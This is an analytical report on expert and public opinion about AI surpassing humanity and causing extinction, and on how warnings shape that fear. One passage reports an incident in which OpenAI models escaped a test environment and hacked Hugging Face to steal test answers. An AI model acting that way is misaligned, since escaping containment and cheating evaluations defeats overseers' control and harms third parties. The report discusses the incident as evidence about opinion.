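Experts also differ in how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Yet 78% of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

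As with the similar pattern in ESPAI, it is unclear whether knowing the arguments makes people worry or worrying leads them to learn the arguments. Either way, unfamiliarity with the arguments better explains the views of a typical researcher than those of the best-known skeptics. Narayanan and Kapoor have written at length about the arguments for AI risk, and the skeptics in *Roots of Disagreement* had spent weeks discussing them with people who believed them.

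### How much would agreement settle?

Disagreement between LEAP's experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so a lot of doubt would remain even if they all agreed.

Suppose three experts expect a milestone in 2040, 2050 and 2060, and each is unsure by about eight years either way. The variance of the three dates, the average squared distance from their mean, is about 67. Each expert's own uncertainty adds about another 67. The total variance is about 133, and its square root gives a typical error of 11.5 years. If the three talked and all settled on 2050 without becoming any surer, the typical error would fall only to about eight years.

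The same holds for any forecast whose uncertainty comes half from disagreement among experts and half from each expert's own doubt. Resolving every disagreement on the panel would narrow the overall range by less than 30%. Each expert's own doubt would remain, and most of it will go away only as AI either reaches the milestones or doesn't.

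## What does the public believe about AI surpassing and threatening humanity?

About half of Americans expect AI to become more intelligent than people. The share who fear that it will end humanity varies widely by poll. Two polls taken within four months of each other in 2026 found 27% and 73%, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

### Do people expect AI to surpass them?

Since 2023, the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how likely AI is to "eventually become more intelligent than people". In a poll of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April 2026, 10% thought this had already happened, 20% thought it very likely, 24% thought it somewhat likely, 27% thought it unlikely, and 19% were not sure (YouGov, 2026). YouGov surveys people who have chosen to join its panel and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population.

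The first three answers add up to 54%, less than three years earlier. In YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults, apparently 57% thought it likely and 6% thought it had already happened. The drop is odd, given how much AI improved in that time. Perhaps people had learned from using chatbots how often they go wrong, but the polls didn't ask for reasons.

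The question gives no date and doesn't define intelligence, so the 54% is weak evidence of whether the public shares Musk's forecast for 2030. A more useful part of the 2026 survey asked respondents to compare AI with professionals in 22 kinds of work, both now and a decade from now.

| Kind of work | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
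| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |
| Average of all 22 | 19% | 23% |

For each kind of work, fewer than half of respondents expected AI to surpass people even by 2036, six years after Musk expects it to surpass all of humanity. Respondents also expected very little change over ten years. The shares were slightly higher when matching people was enough, with 47% expecting AI to be at least as good as scientists at research by 2036.

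Many people who think AI will surpass humans must therefore either expect this to happen much later or become more doubtful when they think about particular jobs, as the researchers ESPAI surveyed may have done when they predicted the date of full automation of labor.

People give AI the most credit for knowing facts. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) found that in July 2026, 44% thought AI was better than humans at factual questions and 18% thought it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and for questions that require creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Americans still rated AI below people on every task included in both its 2023 and 2026 surveys. Younger adults rated AI more highly in another YouGov poll (2026), in which 48% of adults under 45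 considered it at least as good as humans at thinking and reasoning, compared with 31% of older adults.

### The polls on danger

In its longest-running question about danger, YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In October 2025 it asked about likelihood instead, in a poll for Yahoo, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. The lowest recent figure is 27%, the share of registered voters who told the magazine The Argument that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

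Three polls followed in September 2026. Politico asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% said "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). News reports rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the highest figure, with 73% concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The table also includes an earlier poll, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025).

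| Dates | Poll | Sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July to 4 August 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | At least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans" | 69% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov, in Android Central | Americans | Somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% |
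| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Politico, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News | Americans | Worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
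| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

### Why the answers range from 27% to 73%

The same people, with the same beliefs, could produce nearly all of these results. For example, ten people might put the chance that AI ends humanity at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 55, 60 and 80%. If "likely" means more than 50%, three of them think extinction is likely. If a 5% chance is enough for a "moderate risk", six see at least a moderate risk. If a 2% chance is enough to concern someone, seven are concerned. These cutoffs are invented, and people use these words differently, but most would probably require a higher chance to call something likely than to worry about it.

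The polls also asked about different outcomes. The Argument's respondents had to think humanity would probably die out, while Quinnipiac University Poll asked only whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival. Someone certain that governments will keep AI under control could still be concerned about a potential threat.

Pollsters also differ in how they treat undecided people. In the spring 2026 YouGov poll, 18% answered "not sure", but only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 74%, which narrows the gap between them from 28 points to about 20.

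Verasight gave people familiar with the topic only one way to express a lack of concern, "not at all concerned", which 25% chose. YouGov also offered "not very concerned", which 22% chose in spring 2026. Without that option, some of them would probably have said they were somewhat concerned, raising YouGov's total for concern.

Polls that ask about likelihood also disagree. Yahoo and YouGov's figure was nearly twice The Argument's, a difference of 26 points. The Argument surveyed registered voters, who may differ from other adults, but the gap is too large for that to be the main cause. Perhaps some people take "destroy humanity" to mean the end of civilization, which is more plausible than the death of every human being.

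Naming a cause can increase the share of people who say they are concerned about human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. It then asked about nine specific causes, and 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. Concern about extinction in general should be at least as widespread as concern about extinction from any one cause. YouGov calls this inconsistency the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more probable than a broader one that includes it. AI researchers made a similar mistake in ESPAI's questions about extinction.

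Question order seems to matter less. In its first poll, in April 2023, YouGov asked about extinction just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected this had frightened people. YouGov then ran a second poll that moved the "profound risks" question to the end, asked about eight other threats too, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Only 10% chose that answer, and 46% were concerned in both polls.

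Prominent warnings from within the industry may explain part of the difference between June and September 2026, since Politico and Quinnipiac polled after them. But vague wording had already produced figures this high three years earlier. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that in August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore poor evidence that fear has reached a new high.

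### Fear fell and then returned

Comparing answers to the same question over time is a better way to see whether fear has grown. Comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026), but YouGov's question about the end of the human race has an unusually long record. The figures for late 2024 come from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and those for March and June 2025 from YouGov (2025).

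| Dates | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7 to 11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | Not reported | Not reported | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

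A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of nearly four points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 5.5 points. The nine-point rise from late 2024 to spring 2026 is well beyond that. The rise from 43% to 45% could easily be chance, and so could the difference between 46% in 2023 and 45% in 2026. By spring 2026, fear of extinction had only returned to where it was shortly after ChatGPT came out.

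Gallup found the same pattern when it asked whether AI does more harm than good. The share of Americans who thought so fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Attitudes toward AI in daily life changed less over those years. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

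The totals don't show that concern has fallen among younger adults and risen among older ones. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By spring 2026, its figures were 43% and 44%. The age groups in these polls are small, with margins of error of roughly eight points, but both changes are larger than chance would usually produce.

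Young people have become more worried about AI in general since 2023, though apparently less worried about extinction. Pew Research Center found that the share of under-30s who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and that 73% of under-30s now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

### Liberals and conservatives have moved apart

The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives hardly changed over the same period, going from 45% to 44%.

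Other polls show a similar change, though its size varies. The table includes two more polls. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* covers a poll conducted for The Economist from 18 to 21 September 2026.

| Date | What respondents said | Left | Right | Difference |
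|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the human race's existence | 75% of Democrats | 78% of Republicans | −3 |
| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% of Democrats | 18% of Republicans | −6 |
| Spring 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans | 4 |
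| September 2026 | The same | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

The August 2025 result doesn't show that Republicans were more afraid of AI, because respondents could choose only three causes. Climate change was one of the three for 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans, so more Democrats had only two choices left for AI and the other causes.

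The split seems to have appeared mostly during 2026. It is hard to date more exactly because the spring figures compare parties, while YouGov's September figures compare ideologies. Many Democrats call themselves moderates, and liberals and conservatives usually disagree more than Democrats and Republicans do. The best comparison is between Harris and Trump voters. In spring, 52% of Harris voters and 47% of Trump voters were concerned. That gap of five points was ten points in the Politico poll, but the two polls asked different questions.

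Republicans and Democrats disagree less about extinction than about AI's risks in general. Most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, although President Trump has played down such fears. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call this outcome "almost certain". Everyday experience with AI may explain some of the wider gap over its general risks, since YouGov found that Republicans use AI more than Democrats and are more likely to expect it to have good effects on society.

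### Few people rank AI among their main concerns

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought AI would probably cause extinction but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

These figures imply that expecting extinction barely affects whether people name AI as a top issue. If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without naming AI, about 2% expect it and name AI, which is about 7% of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% named AI (about 4 in 73). Rounding makes both percentages imprecise, but given the published numbers, at most about one in nine of those who expect extinction consider AI a top issue.

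People can expect the end of humanity and still care more about the price of groceries. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical until people see it in their own lives, but that opinion could then move very fast. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that voters opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but they did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

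Another possibility is that many people are thinking of the distant future. The Argument's result doesn't specify a date. When YouGov asked in 2023 about the end of humanity from any cause, 51% thought it at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, but only 18% within ten. Voters who expect AI to destroy humanity centuries from now have little reason to make it an election issue.

Some of the fear may also be shallow, because people can call a named disaster "likely" when asked without believing it in a way that would affect their decisions. In that 2023 poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% thought the same about an alien invasion. When YouGov limited people to three causes in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 16% chose AI and 2% chose aliens.

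People worry far more about AI's less dramatic effects than about extinction. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the loss of privacy and 45% about the replacement of jobs. Of the 15 harms other than extinction in that survey, the reinforcement of social biases worried people least, but 37% were still very concerned about it.

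When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many people who say they are afraid of AI are probably thinking of criminals or governments misusing it, rather than the loss of control that Hinton and Bengio warn about.

### More worry, lower probabilities

Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. LEAP's experts were also more hopeful than its public sample. Yet they gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%.

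These answers are compatible, because whether people feel hopeful depends on everything they expect from AI, and LEAP's question covers only one kind of event. At the minimum of 50 deaths, a 62% chance means 31 expected deaths over about 24 years. An expert who thinks AI will help cure common diseases can accept that risk and remain enthusiastic. Someone who puts the chance at 35% but expects to lose their job has more reason to worry. According to Pew Research Center, 71% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years.

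Distrust may make people worry more about AI without making them think a catastrophe is more likely. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People tend to dislike a risk more when someone they distrust imposes it on them, even if they think an accident is unlikely. Many experts, by contrast, build these systems or know the people who do.

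Polls and forecasts also summarize opinion differently. A poll reports how many people chose an answer, while LEAP's 35% is a median. At least half of LEAP's public sample gave 35% or less, so most of them would presumably have said no if a pollster had asked whether such a disaster was likely. They could still have told a pollster they were concerned. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, the median estimate that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was only 2%, which is enough to concern a reasonable person.

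Some of the gap may come from how people read the question. LEAP's public respondents spent less time on each survey than its experts did, and someone answering quickly might picture a catastrophe from a film instead of an accident that kills 50 people. Most of the public respondents had also been diligent participants in earlier studies, so they could be calmer than the Americans who answer ordinary polls.

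A simpler explanation would be that the public doubts AI will become very capable. Answers to YouGov's questions about professional work fit this, but in the study by Karger and colleagues, public respondents thought rapid AI progress was more likely than the economists and superforecasters did.

Members of the public who know AI well resemble the experts in some ways. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them, according to YouGov. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall, according to MarketingProfs. Regular users are also more optimistic. In June 2025, YouGov reported that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one. In the whole population,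 26% expected a positive effect. Familiarity with AI seems to go with both more concern and more optimism, although people who already found AI important may have been quicker to try it.

### Britain, the EU and China

British opinion resembles American opinion where the questions are similar. In an older poll about robots, YouGov found that 21% of Britons thought robots had already surpassed human intelligence, 38% thought they would in time, and 20% doubted that they ever could. The first two groups total 59%, close to the American figures for AI. The comparison is loose because the answer options differ and a question about robots may make people think of factory machines.

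A British poll is easier to compare with expert forecasts because it included dates. *2024 State of AI UK* (Center for Data Innovation, 2024) reports that 47% of UK residents believed AI could reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, down from 49% the year before. By the end of the 2040s, 39% expected it to be ten times more intelligent. The median LEAP expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, though the British poll asked what could happen rather than what was likely. Only 21% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% did not know that leading AI companies were trying to do so.

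YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in September 2026 that worry had recently grown in Britain too. That month, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic" prospect. "Realistic" is another low bar, since someone could call a 5% chance realistic without expecting it to happen.

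Countries differ more in how useful they think AI is. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports a survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands, one of the most skeptical EU countries. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, so the true difference may be smaller. The survey didn't ask about extinction, so Chinese respondents could like AI products and still think a catastrophe is possible, as many American experts do.

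## Do predictions and warnings change what people fear?

Reading or hearing a warning about AI makes people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, at least soon afterwards. Predicting an earlier date doesn't seem to worry them more. It is much harder to tell whether warnings from inside the industry raised public fear in September 2026, because several other things happening then could also have raised it.

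*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts significantly influence how the public sees AI's risks. This is plausible, but a poll taken after a warning can't establish it, since fear may have been rising anyway. In an experiment, researchers can separate the warning's effect from any such trend by choosing at random who receives it.

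### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between February and June 2024. They tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

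Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's ratings, with adjusted P values in parentheses. A P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The values are adjusted for the number of comparisons because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would otherwise pass the usual 5% test by luck even if no headline changed anyone's mind.

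| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
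| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines raised people's average rating of how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a catastrophe by 0.25 on a five-point scale. The average would rise by the same amount if a quarter of readers moved up one step and nobody else moved. The effect is modest, and the evidence for it was weaker on the ten-point scale. Because the question included being capable of causing a catastrophe, people could give a higher rating without thinking that one would happen.

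The results on distraction are less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study found no drop, so the earlier one may well have been due to chance. People also continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, a separate survey, likewise found that people who agreed with one kind of concern about AI tended to agree with the others.

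*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that this is evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open whether institutions are distracted. A person can worry about two problems at once, but money that a regulator spends on one is no longer available for the other.

### Does an earlier date frighten people more?

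For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups in March 2024, the month Musk first gave dates for both of his thresholds. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no timeline.

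Taken together, the three texts made people more concerned about technological unemployment. But the earlier dates generally did not worry people more than the later one, and none of the texts increased support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang note that other research has similarly found that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily make people want policies against it.

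*People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), UC Merced's account of the study, adds that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss when the researchers looked at each date separately. They suggested that a distant date might have seemed more credible. That could be right, but they did not test credibility, and the result doesn't show that the 2060 text worried people more than the 2026 text did. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 0.11 standard deviations. If the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.09, only the first increase would be significant, but the 0.04 difference between them could easily be chance.

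One of the study's three dates, 2030, is the year Musk usually gives for AI surpassing the combined intelligence of all humans. The study doesn't test his forecast, because its texts cited unnamed experts and were about jobs. But its results make it less likely that his forecasts frighten people mainly because the dates are so soon.

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten Britons agreed with Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could do away with half of entry-level office jobs within five years. This doesn't show that the forecast changed their minds, since they may have thought so already.

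### A book talk at Harvard

The study that found the largest changes of opinion has the weakest design. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers before and after the event.

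About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The main question was adapted from ESPAI's question on extinction or severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which overstates the change. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

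| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, as one would expect of people hearing an argument for the first time. The experts' decline comes from two people. The first column also has a problem, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk might decide in retrospect that they had known very little.

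The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares's talk, its median estimate was already about ten times that of the AI researchers in ESPAI, although the researchers' question didn't assume unimpeded development. People who disliked the talk may have left before the second survey, and those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. There was no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed without the talk. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own argument. The survey is decent evidence that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in an hour, but the size of the change wouldn't carry over to the public.

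### Warnings from the heads of AI companies

Who gives the warning may matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI. In the first round, at the end of July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies building AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

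Both groups supported the six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Present-day problems such as job losses and harm to children may have been enough reason to support them.

For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a real incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that in July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made catastrophe seem plausible, which the executives' warnings had failed to do.

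It is unclear how much weight this evidence deserves. Engagious doesn't say who paid for the work, how many people took part, or how it recruited them. In the second script, it also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, argued instead that AI is dehumanizing, and admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the rest of the script more persuasive.

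The test also doesn't isolate Musk's influence, because the script cited him together with Altman and Amodei. A proper test would randomly assign people to groups and show two of them the same forecast, attributed to Musk in one and to an unnamed scientist in the other, while another group saw no forecast. None of the experiments described so far did this, so they can't show how Musk's own prediction affects public opinion.

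Polls don't settle whether Musk's predictions changed what people fear. In late 2024, about eight months after he gave his dates and his 10 to 20% estimate, YouGov found that 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, according to MarketingProfs. That was ten points lower than in April 2023. His forecasts evidently did not cause a large and lasting rise in fear, unless something else cancelled it out, but they could have had a small effect that the polls missed.

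### The warnings of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that such resignations were not new, but that this time people who still worked at the company supported him. Hubinger gave his estimate of the extinction risk when he publicly agreed with Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

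Politico began polling six days later and found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore took this to mean that most Americans were "buying" the warnings of AI leaders. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented the same figure as a measure of fear. But one poll can't show that opinion changed, let alone why. Comparing it with an earlier poll with a different question doesn't help much, because wording strongly affects how people answer. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 37% of people chose a middle answer about AI when Pew offered one.

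Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) provides a better comparison. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos had been asking the same question since March. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September. The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 4.2 points, so the rise could be chance. The question was also about AI's current effect on society, while Coxon and Hubinger were warning about extinction.

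In the same poll, 69% of people said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. This suggests that many had a chance to hear the warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings changed their minds. People who already worry about AI are probably more likely to follow news about it.

### What would count as evidence?

Polls could show that the September warnings raised fear only if they asked about extinction in the same words shortly before 7 September and again soon after. The rise would also have to be larger than chance would explain and faster than the existing trend. The share of Americans concerned about extinction rose nine points in the 16 months between late 2024 and spring 2026. At that average pace, it would rise about three more points in the next five months even if Coxon had no effect.

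The claim that warnings raise fear would be more convincing if the same people answered both times and those who heard the warnings changed more than otherwise similar people who didn't. Fear of extinction should also have risen more than fears the warnings hardly mentioned, such as those about schools or electricity use. If all these fears rose together, it is more likely that people became more negative about AI in general.

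The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to providing the necessary baseline. It surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March and put the same core questions to a similar number, mostly the same people, in June and July. A third round after September could show who had changed their minds, but it couldn't easily separate the effect of Coxon's warning from the effects of the Hugging Face attack or of a late-July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for ways to slow the automation of AI research. Both the attack and the letter became public near the end of the June–July survey or between the survey and Coxon's resignation. Marks's own warning mentioned such hacks, so people got partly the same message from the warning and the attack.

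Job fears are another possible cause, and they had been growing for much longer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used the same question in both surveys and found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pew Research Center also found that worry about job losses was rising before September. But fear of extinction doesn't always rise and fall with job fears. In the months after March 2025, YouGov found that concern about extinction grew while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry.

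People's own use of AI could also affect what they fear. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found in July 2026 that 59% of Americans thought they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Some of them may have become worried by seeing what the systems can do. Some of the recent worry has little to do with extinction. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that young adults account for a rise in concerns about the environment and education.

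Party politics is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Since 2023, concern about extinction has risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, according to YouGov. If warnings frightened everyone equally, concern should have risen in both groups. Perhaps liberals came to see AI as a project of their political opponents. But the Engagious groups suggest another explanation, that both sides heard the executives' warnings and only liberals believed them. In that case, the warnings would have partly caused the split. A poll can't test this, but an experiment could, by giving the same warning to randomly chosen liberals and conservatives.

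In a Quinnipiac University poll at the end of September, people were more worried about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. Hubinger's warning was about AI acting on its own, so this result counts against a strong effect from the September warnings.

### Conflicting forecasts and missed dates

People who follow the subject hear conflicting predictions that superintelligence is a year or decades away, and that the chance of extinction is almost zero or above 10%. This disagreement could make them worry more, if they reason that nobody is in control. It could also lead them to conclude that the experts don't know, or to lose interest. None of the studies above varied how much disagreement people saw, so the evidence on this is indirect.

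The Harvard event comes closest to a test, because the audience heard objections as well as warnings. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk rose from 17% to 28% during the event, and newcomers gained the most confidence. Hearing both sides evidently didn't confuse this audience, but they had come to hear a speaker with a definite answer, and a moderator raising objections is milder than two experts contradicting each other.

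People who feel more confident about AI don't necessarily understand it better. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of people who use AI daily said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all respondents. But when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%. People who are confident in their understanding may dismiss forecasts that don't fit what they have seen chatbots do.

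Menon and Zhang's results suggest some indifference, since a forecast of mass job losses within two years did not change people's policy views. But many may already have had settled opinions on a basic income. The conservatives in the first Engagious round seem more distrustful than indifferent. They heard three powerful men warn about their own product and were not persuaded. Participants were no more impressed by an optimistic script that promised dramatic gains in health and food production. They may discount large claims about AI in either direction.

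It is also unclear whether missed dates make later warnings less credible. Musk's deadlines for AI to become smarter than any individual passed in July 2025 and at the end of that year, yet concern about extinction was slightly higher in spring 2026 than in June 2025. This is only weak evidence that missed dates do little damage, because most people probably never knew the dates, and those who did had also watched AI improve. A better test would show all participants a new forecast after reminding half of them that an earlier one by the same person had failed.

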